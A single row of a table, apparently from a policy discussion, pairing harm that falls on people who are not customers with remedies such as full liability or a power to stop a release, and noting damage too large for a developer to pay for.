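| Harm falls on people who aren't customers | Liability for all harm, or a power to stop a release | Damage too large for the developer to pay for |
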